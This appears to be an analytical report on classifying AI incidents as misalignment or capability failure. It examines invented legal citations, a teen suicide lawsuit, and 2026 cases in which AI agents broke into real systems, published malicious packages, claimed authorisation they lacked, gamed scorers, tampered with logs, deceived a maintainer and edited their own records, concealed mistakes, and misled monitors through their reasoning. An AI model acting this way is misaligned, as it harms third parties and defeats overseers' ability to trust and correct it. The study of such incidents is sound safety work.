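The two sides disagree on almost every point that the coder needs. Adam's parents say that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him and validated his plans, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. OpenAI replies that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both could be true of one long series of conversations. OpenAI also points out that he told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that had begun years before he used it, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death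 by Suicide* (2025) reports. That history makes it more likely that he would have died without the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the conversations made no difference, since a reply may have the most effect on a person already at risk.

The parents and OpenAI also disagree about what the developer wanted. The parents call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", while OpenAI argues that Adam repeatedly bypassed the safety mechanisms. The developer reading goes by stated policy, and OpenAI's defence implies that it did not want ChatGPT to give such help. The user reading is harder to apply. A better-aligned chatbot would have changed nothing if this reading means granting each request, but if it means serving what a boy in distress would have wanted on reflection, the answer is probably close to the one under the affected-party reading.

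Adam's parents say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of his mentions of suicide. If they are right, a person who acted on those flags might have saved him, even without a more perceptive model.

The chat transcripts OpenAI gave the court are under seal, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* (2025), so a coder can't check either account. The developer and affected-party readings give a range of 10 to 60 percent, which seems about as precise as the public evidence allows. The coder should mark the case as disputed and revise the range if the transcripts become public. Even a high figure would not settle whether OpenAI is legally liable.

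In incident 1139, Northbound Processing asked the High Court in Johannesburg to make South Africa's diamond regulator release a refining licence. Its written argument cited cases that don't exist. According to the judgment in *Northbound Processing v. SA Diamond Regulator* (2025), one of its barristers explained that he had been short of time and had used an online subscription tool called Legal Genius. The court found no deliberate attempt to mislead it, but referred the lawyers to their professional body for investigation.

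The harm fell mainly on the lawyers. Northbound still won an order for the release of its licence, at least temporarily. Nobody wanted false citations, so the three readings agree here as well. The lawyers could have prevented the incident by looking up the cases, but the senior barrister gave the document only a "sense-check". The judge noticed while drafting his judgment that two of the cases did not exist.

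A tool that knew South African law better would probably have cited real cases. A tool that knew no more than the actual one but had different aims could have left the citations out or marked them as doubtful, if it had some reason to doubt them. If there is a 50 percent chance that it had such a reason, and a 70 percent chance that omitting or flagging the citations would have kept them out of the filing, then there is a 35 percent chance that different aims would have prevented the incident.

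| Case | Main cause | User reading | Developer reading | Affected-party reading | What else could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Misuse | 0% | 7% | 10% | Calling the daughter back |
| Officer and plate reader (1697) | Misuse | 0% | Under 5% | Under 5% | A warrant requirement; closing his account, for the 2024 search |
| Arrest after a false face match | Capability failure | 10% | 10% | 10% | Independent evidence before the arrest |
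| Amazon Flex dismissals (111) | Structural | 10% | 10% | 40% | Appeal to a human manager |
| Adam Raine | Disputed | 0–60% | 10–60% | 10–60% | Possibly a person acting on the monitoring flags |
| Invented case law (1139) | Capability failure or misalignment | 35% | 35% | 35% | Looking up the cases |

### Could not know, or had reason to doubt

The figure for the court filing depends mostly on a guess about whether Legal Genius had evidence that its citations might be false. The scribe's case depends on the same kind of guess, as does any other case in which a system makes a false statement that nobody wanted.

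To show a capability failure here, the coder has to find that the tool could not avoid presenting an invented case as a real one. Finding that it didn't know the right cases isn't enough, because the lawyer didn't need it to know more cases. His senior colleague told the court that the legal points in question were so well established that they required no authority at all, so an answer with no citations would have served the lawyer better than the one he got.

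Sometimes a model has no reason to doubt a case it cites. Its training data may include a filing in which another lawyer cited an invented case, and the model may have learned that case along with the real ones. At the other extreme, a tool may search a database of judgments, find nothing, and write down a case name anyway. Many invented citations probably fall between these extremes. The model writes something that looks like a citation because legal arguments usually have one at that point, and it may have no internal signal of whether the case is real.

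This may still be dishonest if the model can tell remembering from inventing. A lawyer who makes up a case name knows he has no source for it, so we would call him a liar even if he hasn't checked that no such case exists. A model that can't tell the difference seems to lack an ability that better aims would not supply. Some models may be able to tell and others not, so this distinction doesn't settle any particular incident by itself.

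A coder with access to the same version of a tool can test whether it can recognise citations it invented. Suppose the coder collects 20 invented citations and 20 real ones of similar obscurity, then asks in a new conversation whether each case exists. If the tool flags 18 of the invented cases and 3 of the real ones as doubtful, it can tell them apart fairly well, and an aligned model with the same abilities could have checked its answer before giving it. If it flags 18 of the invented cases and 17 of the real ones, it is probably just agreeing with a sceptical questioner. Without the real cases, the coder could not distinguish these two results.

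Asking the original question repeatedly is less informative. If the tool cites a different case for the same legal point in each of ten attempts, it was probably guessing. But it produced each answer without access to the other nine, so the variation doesn't show that it had reason to doubt any one of them at the time.

Under Shah and colleagues' test, a false statement counts as misaligned if a probe of the model's internals could detect that it is false. This does not show that better alignment would have prevented the statement. If the model cannot use that signal when it writes, an aligned model with the same abilities could not use it either. A false citation could therefore count as misalignment under their definition even if better alignment would not have prevented it.

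Coders who can't test the tool can at least look at what kind of falsehood it produced. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps a database of court cases involving AI hallucinations. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford describes his categories, which include citing invented cases, misquoting or misrepresenting real ones, and relying on cases that a later court has overturned. If a case was overturned after the model's training ended, the training data may have contained no sign of it. An invented case is more suspicious, and a false quotation from a judgment that the user had uploaded is more suspicious still, because the model could have compared the two texts.

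The barrister told the court that Legal Genius was advertised as "exclusively trained on South African legal judgments and legislation". Even if that is true, it is weak evidence that the tool's citations were reliable, because a model trained only on real judgments can still combine two real names into a case that never happened. The claim does help explain why he trusted the output, and so why a small warning might not have stopped him. Leaving out the doubtful cases would have worked even if he wasn't paying attention.

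Courts can avoid this problem. The Johannesburg judge adopted an English court's reasoning that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check that research against authoritative sources, whatever went on inside the tool. The MIT classification also avoids it, because the labels on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1139* ("AI", "unintentional" and "false or misleading information") fit an honest mistake and a careless invention equally well. Some AI agents leave written reasoning in which they notice a problem and carry on, but the public record of this case contains nothing similar.

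A coder without further evidence should split the cause between the two codes, for example 50 percent capability failure and 50 percent misalignment, and write down what would change the split. Always choosing the more likely code would be worse, because a slight lean towards capability failure would then remove every such incident from the misalignment count. The effect on a whole sample can be large. If 40 of 200 incidents are false statements of this kind, and the chance that alignment would have prevented each one is raised from 10 to 60 percent, their contribution to the total rises from 2 to 12 percentage points.

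## Classifying the AI agent incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI agents being trained or tested broke into outsiders' computer systems. Nobody had told the agents to attack those outsiders, so these incidents are the clearest candidates for misalignment in the public record. Investigators still disagree about why the incidents happened, and one developer changed its explanation within six weeks.

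In *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) sort 18 agent incidents into 16 groups and rate the evidence about who acted separately from the evidence about why. In 13 groups, they have high confidence that an autonomous agent did what the reports describe. They have high confidence about the cause in only one group, an academic experiment on pricing.

Sometimes even the first question is unresolved. The highest-scoring incident in Shaffer Shane and colleagues' collection is an agent's post shaming a matplotlib maintainer. Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence about it because the agent's operator was anonymous and came forward only later. If the operator told the agent to write the post, the cause was misuse.

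### Anthropic's first explanation

In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. All three were doing "capture the flag" exercises built by a partner company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to find a piece of secret information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but by mistake they did. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

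Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, copied the company's user data, and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. After its target machine shut down, an internal research model broke into unrelated systems nearby and stopped when it recognised a real company.

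Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called these events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that runs the test.) Because such exercises often contain realistic details, Anthropic thought it arguably reasonable for a model that believed it had no internet access to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. It also noted that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models behaving better.

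On this account, the incidents were mostly capability failures in a badly configured deployment, because a model that sincerely but wrongly thinks it is attacking a simulation is still trying to do what its evaluators want. But the July report already contained some evidence against this. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned its way back to the view that everything was simulated.

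### What changed the judgement

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions. On 9 September, it published a full assessment and withdrew the July explanation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed.

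The assessment identifies two forms of misalignment. "Biased reasoning" means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify carrying on. "Recklessness" means continuing the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic nonetheless thinks that none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The new evidence came mostly from experiments on the transcripts. Anthropic took the results that Mythos 5 had received during the incident, showed them one at a time to separate copies of the model, and asked whether each came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly labelled only about 1 percent that way. Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, which counts against classifying the incident as a capability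 failure. Part of the gap is reasonable, though, because a model whose prompt rules out internet access has some reason to discount realistic details, and the copies were asked directly whether the results were real, while the original was not.

Stronger evidence comes from another experiment, in which Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the systems were real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the rate at which it acted against outside systems stayed at about 45 percent. If a sincere belief in the simulation had caused its behaviour, the added doubt should have made it act less often. The model stopped publishing by the original route only when a line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and in 22 percent of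 those re-runs it looked for a simulated way to publish instead.

The model's answers also shifted for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 percent when the questioner asked why it was going ahead despite those odds. It admitted possible harm in 27 percent of answers when the question came as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13 percent otherwise.

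None of this proves that Mythos 5 knew it was on the real internet, but a coder may not need to settle that to classify the incident. A model that was trying to do what its evaluators wanted and saw a 5 percent chance of attacking strangers would have stopped or at least checked. Mythos 5 never tested its surroundings systematically. By this argument, the incident was misalignment even if Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was not on the real internet. Someone who thinks 1 percent was an honest estimate could still call the incident a capability failure.

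The internal research model did check at length, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. In July, Anthropic had found it reassuring that this model eventually stopped. But when Anthropic re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of attempts, so the original stop may have been luck. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task within four turns of losing its target every time.

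The July explanation doesn't fit Opus 4.7, because it recognised that the company was real. In answer to follow-up questions, it called the company real 89 percent of the time, yet claimed to have authorisation 75 percent of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorisation, it acknowledged in every case that it had none. In re-runs, further proof that the company existed barely changed how often it accessed the site (67 percent instead of 69). A notice on the site forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and a firm note from the operator cut it to zero.

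Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and has agreed to investigate independently. The incident happened in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into a third party's machine that it took to be part of the exercise. Anthropic is less concerned about this case than about the others. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

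### Alignment alone or configuration alone

The three readings give the same answer to the question about alignment for all four incidents, because Anthropic was both the developer and the user, and neither it nor the victims wanted attacks on real companies. The four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company count as one event under the rule given earlier.

Correct configuration alone would almost certainly have prevented each incident, since the models reached the internet by a path that someone had left open. Better alignment alone would probably have prevented the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents, because both models had information that contradicted what they were doing. The early Opus 4.6 case is less clear. The model tried to stop, and Anthropic found that it almost never considered that its targets might be unrelated to the exercise, so it may have attacked partly because it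 misunderstood its situation. A working command for giving up would probably also have prevented that attack.

Anthropic's tests also suggest that the cybersecurity filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But the instructions for the exercise triggered those filters before the model had done anything, so the filters would have prevented the break-ins only by stopping the whole test.

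### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident involved agents at OpenAI. In July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on a cybersecurity benchmark of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, 93 percent of the discussion on the board was about the unsolved tasks.

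Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific reposted. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had worked out a way to cheat on the whole benchmark. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

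Everyone accepts that the agents did it, but there are three accounts of why. According to Hugging Face, the agent apparently inferred that the platform held the solutions and tried to steal them. METR found that agents most often joined because they were curious about the scorer and hoped to fool it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer, but in their reasoning they wrongly described the scorer as also checking whether they had used the intended method.

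A coder can assign the same code under all three accounts. OpenAI wanted the agents to solve the tasks, not to attack another company, and METR documented agents that joined in after writing that the activity was out of scope. Some agents refused on ethical grounds. If they ran on the same model as the attackers, the model was evidently able to behave better. The dispute matters more for the remedy than for the code, because on OpenAI's account, telling the agents plainly how the scoring worked might have removed their reason to attack.

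The coder should imagine that every agent ran on an aligned model, in which case the attack very probably would not have happened. Aligning only one agent would have made no difference, because hundreds of others would have carried on and caused the same harm.

It is less clear here than in Anthropic's case that correct configuration would have prevented the incident. The Claude models used an open path, whereas OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. The agents also persisted after an outage led OpenAI to rebuild the service they were using as a message board, and they had the board running again four days after the outage. A tighter environment would have removed some routes, but these agents might have found others. An OpenAI team also noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but nobody acted on it adequately. OpenAI reports that its current monitor would have alerted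 security staff more than a day before the breach.

### Nineteen actions in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from both companies between 25 and 28 July. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, across 35. This is the only one of these cases where we know how many runs had no such action. The rate of about 8 percent is still a poor guide to public use, because the institute had switched off the developers' filters.

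In the most serious run, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

The institute had turned internet access on deliberately, so no path had been left open by mistake. Removing the access would have prevented the actions, but it would have changed the deployment decision, which the coder holds fixed. Some prompts contained an error that led agents to conclude that the task had no permitted solution. Correct prompts might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but the institute found that agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same things.

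The edited history is perhaps the strongest evidence of misalignment in any of the incidents. The agent disguised what it had done when a person objected, so it had registered the objection, and it is hard to believe that a government tester wanted a stranger deceived. Both points count against the argument that the agent was following its instructions because nobody had specifically told it not to deceive people. But because the maintainer refused, the incident was close to a near miss and would add little or nothing to the share of harm that better alignment would have averted.

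### What OpenAI reported from training

Lemieux and Abouzeid list six more kinds of behaviour that OpenAI reported from its training runs. They have high confidence that an agent acted in all six, but low confidence about the cause in five. OpenAI warns that its reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs.

One model had to find earnings data for a county. It failed to get the data, even after using a leaked access key, and then gave nine figures that it claimed to have copied from a website's chart. A working data source would probably have prevented this. So would an honest answer that the data was unavailable, which the model was surely able to give. Another model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file.

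During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of the model left themselves notes with instructions to conceal mistakes, and often followed those instructions. OpenAI hypothesizes that deceptive answers had earned higher rewards. If so, the grading was at fault. Because grading helps shape a model's aims, a coder should still record misalignment, with the grading as its cause, rather than a configuration error that leaves the model's alignment intact. A different model wrote itself a persona free of a chatbot's usual roles, and agents shared files through public websites despite instructions.

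The sixth kind of behaviour was using a software repository as a message board. It began in May, when an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. If the file was missing because someone had set the task up wrongly, a correct setup would have prevented the note. Whether the note was misaligned is also debatable, since a person who lacks a file normally asks a colleague, and the agent may have had no better way to report the problem. This reasoning does not extend to the later break-in at another company.

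Most of these behaviours harmed nobody outside OpenAI, so they belong in the separate list of training events. But they are relevant to Anthropic's claim that its own incidents are unlikely to recur in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. Transluce, an independent laboratory, found that agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks had probed public data providers for weaknesses on three occasions, all unsuccessfully. It linked two of these to OpenAI's agents. Anthropic's own simulations of everyday coding work provide similar evidence, since Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in about 60 percent of them.

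The confidence ratings in the table are from Lemieux and Abouzeid, who rate Anthropic's four incidents together. The percentages are rough judgements of the chance that each remedy alone would have prevented the incident.

| Incident | Confidence about the cause | Aligned model alone | Correct configuration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | Medium | 90% | Over 95% |
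| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Medium | 85% | Over 95% |
| Internal research model attacks its target's neighbours | Medium | 80% | Over 95% |
| Early Opus 4.6 attacks a third party | Medium | 60% | Over 95% |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | Medium | 90% | 70% |
| Unsanctioned actions in the British tests | Medium | 90% | 20% |
| Invented earnings figures | Low | 90% | 60% |

### What inside evidence adds

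A coder who read only the July report would have attributed Anthropic's incidents mainly to configuration, then changed that classification in September, although nobody had revised the account of what the models did. The classification would have changed because of evidence that only the developer had.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors (such as training data and the developer's standing instructions), contextual factors (such as the task and the available tools), and cognitive errors in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. To identify which of these contributed to an incident, investigators need activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Public databases seldom have this material because reporting is voluntary and an agent's reasoning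 may be sensitive.

In the Mythos 5 case, the tool information shows the open connection, and the documentation shows a prompt that set no limits. The logs record what the model did and saw. An investigator with access to the model can also run experiments. The scheme does not by itself separate misalignment from capability failure, because a "cognitive error" can be either a misunderstanding or a bad decision. An agent that misreads the evidence because it is biased toward finishing the task seems to make both errors at once.

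More evidence can change an incident's classification in either direction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a forum post on what it calls "model forensics", argues that a bad action alone doesn't show misalignment, and that researchers who investigated worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations. Anthropic's investigation led away from a benign explanation. The company had every transcript in July but still misjudged the cause, partly because it was in a hurry to disclose. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings.

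### Why reasoning traces do not settle motive

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this trace is often the only evidence a developer publishes of what happened inside the model. It can show what information the model had taken in. For example, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing to the real registry would be wrong, so it had clearly considered that possibility. But the trace can't show why the model went ahead, because models don't write down everything that influences them and may justify a step they would have taken anyway.

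Training can make traces even less informative. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that a model can learn to hide its cheating if developers penalise it for reasoning about how to cheat. Traces can also mislead other AI systems. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because the talk of a simulation there misled it. The monitor flagged about 50 percent when it could see only the actions and their results.

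Anthropic also examined Mythos 5 with tools that translate its internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model referred to its surroundings as simulated, the tools found an internal signal that the surroundings were real. This is close to the evidence needed to meet Shah and colleagues' test for misalignment, but the tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the result only weakly suggestive.

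### Re-running the task with another model

A more direct test is to put a different model in the same situation. If an equally capable model doesn't cause the harm, the harm depended on something about the first model other than its capability. Anthropic did this by giving other Claude models the incident transcripts up to just before a harmful step.

In re-runs from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package, it held back about 23 percent of the time. The newer Mythos 5.1 held back in about 85 percent of re-runs, and Opus 5 in all of them. This is good evidence that a model that already exists could have avoided the incident. But which model is safer depends on the incident. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 in the internal research model's transcript, it held back in almost none of the re-runs, while the older Opus 4.6 held back in about 85 percent.

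These re-runs covered a single turn, which can make a model look safer than it would be over a run of many hours. If a model has an 85 percent chance of holding back at each of five independent decisions, it has only a 44 percent chance of holding back at all five. The models were also continuing a transcript that another model had written, so they started from that model's plans and mistakes.

Anthropic therefore built simulations of the exercise and ran each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of 150 runs, compared with 31 percent for Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were fake. Because the surroundings were in fact fake, the results don't show how the models would behave in a real system that they mistook for a simulation. The program that ran the simulations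 also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

The counterfactual requires changing a model's aims but not its abilities, and changing the model usually changes both. One of Anthropic's comparisons comes closer to isolating the aims. Anthropic built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in which every step was easy, so that the result would depend more on willingness than skill. Claude Opus 4.8 never carried out the attack, but a variant that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage cheating for reward did so in 38 percent of runs. To apply this to the real attack, OpenAI would have to compare versions of its own model with and without the training that it suspects.

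## A study that found misalignment behind most workplace incidents

Only a developer can re-run its own model, but anyone can use a language model to ask a counterfactual question about hundreds of published incidents. De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) did this with workplace incidents from the AIID in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, and concluded that misaligned AI had caused 83.6 percent of the incidents they tested. MIT's classifier, applied to an earlier copy of the same database, put fewer than 1 percent of incidents under misaligned goals.

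Most of the gap comes from the definition of misalignment. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call an AI system misaligned if the traits it shows in a task differ from the ones workers would have preferred. "Trait mismatch" is a clearer name, because the definition includes systems that were trying to do what their users wanted but did it badly.

### From 1,256 incidents to 214

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues collected all 1,256 incidents in the database up to November 2025 and used GPT-5 to identify those that had happened at work. An incident qualified if a worker or an organisation was using AI to support, automate or manage a job task. The prompt excluded malicious uses such as fraud, and incidents that affected only customers or the public. This left 286 incidents. Because this step removed most misuse, shares calculated from the remaining incidents can't describe AI harm in general.

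The next step matched the incidents to job tasks from O*NET, a US government database of short descriptions of what people do in each occupation. An earlier survey had covered 171 of these tasks in 12 sectors. GPT-5 rated how far each incident involved each task on a scale from 0 to 3. Only a 3 counted, meaning that the use of AI in that task was the main source of the incident. This produced 214 incidents with 482 "task occurrences". If a lawyer used AI for both research and drafting, for example, one incident would contain two occurrences.

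This filter makes a later but-for test easier to pass, because the incidents that remain are those in which a change to the AI was already likely to have made a difference. For example, an incident in which a doctor also overlooked an obvious error might get a 2, because the AI was only a partial source, and be excluded.

### Twelve pairs of traits and two questions

The preferences came from a survey in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* by Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026). They asked 202 American workers what an AI system should be like when it helps with tasks the workers knew well, and 197 American developers how they would design it. They recruited both groups through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

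Each of twelve questions set two traits against each other on a five-point scale. Should the system:

- handle complex work or routine work?
- address people's emotions or just handle data?
- be fast or explainable?
- be open to challenge or definitive?
- be personalised or general?
- be warm or businesslike?
- be polite or straightforward?
- be tolerant or strict?
- be precise or basic?
- be flexible or determined?
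- be insightful or simple?
- be imaginative or practical?

An average below 3 meant that workers preferred one trait, and an average above 3 the other. Some tasks had only three raters, so one person could decide the result. For example, if two workers answered 2 and 3, a third answer of 3 would bring the average to 2.7, but a 5 would bring it to 3.3.

GPT-5 then read the reports on each incident and judged, for each trait, whether the AI had shown it when the worker needed the opposite, and whether the incident would not have occurred otherwise. If both were true and the surveyed workers had also preferred the opposite trait, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues counted the mismatch as a cause. They classified an incident as caused by misaligned AI if it had at least one such mismatch. By this rule, 179 incidents and 378 task occurrences qualified. Two researchers checked the labels for 100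 incidents and largely agreed with them.

### What the AI was and what workers wanted

The share of incidents with a mismatch ranged from 81 percent in data analysis to 97 percent in the legal sector. In 58.8 percent of the task occurrences with a mismatch, the AI was "basic" where workers wanted it to be "precise". The percentages in the table add up to more than 100 because one occurrence can have several mismatches. The last column gives a rough judgement of what would usually have to change to remove the mismatch.

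| The AI was | Workers wanted | Share of mismatched task occurrences | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Precise | 58.8% | Skill |
| Simple | Insightful | 26.9% | Skill |
| General | Personalised | 24.1% | Skill, or information about the person |
| Suited to routine work | Suited to complex work | 11.9% | Skill |
| Strict | Tolerant | 10.8% | The operator's rules |
| Imaginative | Practical | 9.9% | Skill or aims |
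| Tolerant | Strict | 8.6% | Aims, or the operator's rules |
| Polite, even if not fully honest | Straightforward | 0.4% | Aims |

The most common problem differed by sector. In legal work it was imaginative AI, which invented references, as in the South African court filing. In human resources it was AI that was too fast and too definitive, as in Amazon's dismissal of its Flex drivers. Fast AI incidents became less common over the years, while imaginative AI incidents increased after 2022, probably because of generative AI.

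The paper is inconsistent in some of its figures. It gives the main result as 83, 83.4 and 83.6 percent, the number of incidents without a mismatch as 35 and 37, and the number of news reports on the 179 incidents as 720 and 790. It also says that 66 incidents dropped out because they had no matching task, but the total fell by 72, from 286 to 214. These differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

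### When imprecision counts as misalignment

The prompt describes a precise system as "highly skilled and precise" and a basic one as "fast and simple even if less perfect". So for the most common mismatch, GPT-5 was in effect judging whether a more skilled system would have avoided the incident. A capability failure, such as an AI scribe mishearing a patient, therefore counts as misalignment in this study.

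The wording also makes this mismatch hard to avoid. Few people would ask for a less perfect system to do a central part of their job, and almost any error suggests that a system was not highly skilled. Even so, GPT-5 left this label off about 41 percent of the mismatched occurrences. The wording probably also explains why most mismatches ran in only one direction. No incident involved AI that was too warm or too explainable. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues present this asymmetry as a finding, but several of the pairs contrast a strength with its absence, and a system seldom causes an incident by having too much of a strength.

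Some of the traits describe the product around the model more than the model. In incident 194, an automated system supervised technical workers and made decisions about field deployments. It produced false positives, and the automation team could not turn it off. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treat this as a case where the AI was definitive but engineers wanted it to be open to challenge. An off switch would have helped, but as a safeguard rather than by making the model better aligned.

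Because one mismatch out of twelve traits is enough to classify an incident as misaligned, labeling errors could also inflate the result. If GPT-5 wrongly reported a mismatch for each trait 2 percent of the time, and these errors were independent, the study would classify more than a fifth of incidents with no real mismatch as misaligned. Such errors can't explain the whole result, because 145 of the 214 incidents, or 68 percent, had at least two mismatches. But two mismatches may describe the same flaw. An invented court case, for example, is enough for an AI to be labeled both too imaginative and too basic. Among incidents where lawyers used AI for legal research, 93 percent had the first label and 80 percent had the second, so at least 73 percent had both.

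### The case for the wider definition

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues have good reasons to define alignment as they do. They work in human-computer interaction, which is concerned with whether systems suit their users, and they argue that what counts as aligned depends on the task. A lawyer drafting a contract needs precision, while someone brainstorming may want exploratory ideas even if some are wrong. They cite research in which language models failed at summarising clinical reports because the models were too structured for clinicians who wanted flexibility. The models may well have been trying to help, but they still didn't meet the clinicians' needs.

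Kawakami (2026), in *AI Failure Loops in devalued work*, makes the related argument that AI systems for school teaching, social work and home health care are often built on reductionist understandings of the work. If she is right, some of what looks like a system's lack of skill began with a developer who didn't understand the job. A vendor may also have been able to supply a careful system but sold a quickly built one because it was cheaper. A coder who records only a capability failure will miss both causes.

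A company that wants to improve its product may find a list of trait mismatches more useful than a judgment about the model's intentions. But the 83.6 percent figure overstates the share of incidents that alignment research could have prevented, because preventing many of them would have required better models, better products or a different decision about what to sell.

The definition also leaves open whose wishes matter. The surveyed workers were not the people in the incidents, and they were all American, while the court filing was in Johannesburg. Their answers show what people in an occupation generally want. That is close to alignment with the user when a lawyer chooses a research tool for himself, but further from it when an employer runs the system. For example, human resources workers in the survey wanted explainable AI, but Amazon may have wanted speed, and the people who lost their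 work were drivers.

*No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) finds that workers without expertise or labour market power are less successful at getting workplace AI harms fixed and have to turn to the law or regulators. On that account, the drivers' main problem was that they had little power to make Amazon change the system, and a survey of human resources staff would not have given them more.

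### Whether developers were responsible

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues attribute 73.6 percent of the mismatched task occurrences to developers. They attribute a mismatch to developers when the surveyed developers wanted at least one trait that the AI showed but the workers did not want. The paper's counts, 293 of 378, give 77.5 percent instead.

Both figures are weak evidence about the people who built these systems. The surveyed developers were Prolific users with technical jobs who said how they would design a hypothetical tool. The survey did not include Amazon's engineers, but De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote one who said the company considered the benefits of Flex to "far outweigh the collateral damage". That quote is better evidence about that one case than the survey is.

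The original survey results also fit the attribution poorly. The AI in the incidents most often lacked insight, personalisation and precision. When Ranjit and colleagues compared workers with developers across 19 sectors, they found no sector with a significant gap on insight or personalisation, and only two with a gap on precision. The largest disagreement was about politeness, where developers wanted polite systems and workers wanted straightforward ones, but excessive politeness accounts for almost none of the incidents. Both sets of results can still be right, because Ranjit and colleagues used a language model to extend the ratings to 10,131 tasks, whereas the incident study used human ratings of individual tasks. However, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues treat a gap of more than half a point as a disagreement, and averages from as few as three people differ by chance.

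Accepting the attribution would weaken the case for alignment, at least under the developer reading, because a system that developers deliberately made fast and basic was already doing what they wanted. In the remaining quarter of occurrences, workers and developers wanted the same traits, but the AI lacked them. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that limited capabilities may be part of the reason.

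### What would remain under intent alignment

Removing the "basic" cases would not separate misalignment from lack of skill. It would leave 41.2 percent of the mismatched occurrences, or about 74 of the 179 incidents if incidents followed the same pattern. These would still include many "simple" and "general" systems that lacked skill. It would also remove most of the invented citations, some of which an aligned tool might have left out.

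A better method is to estimate how often a model with the same abilities but better aims would have prevented this kind of incident. Under the user reading, the cases tested earlier give a rough range of 10 percent (the false face match and the Amazon dismissals) to 35 percent (the court filing). If that range applies to all 179 incidents, and alignment would have prevented none of the other 35, it would have prevented 18 to 63 of the 214 incidents. That is 8 to 29 percent, compared with the published 83.6 percent. The lower half of the range seems more likely because the most common mismatches look like a lack of skill. Someone with the labels for each incident could narrow the range by rereading a random sample and asking separately about skill and aims.

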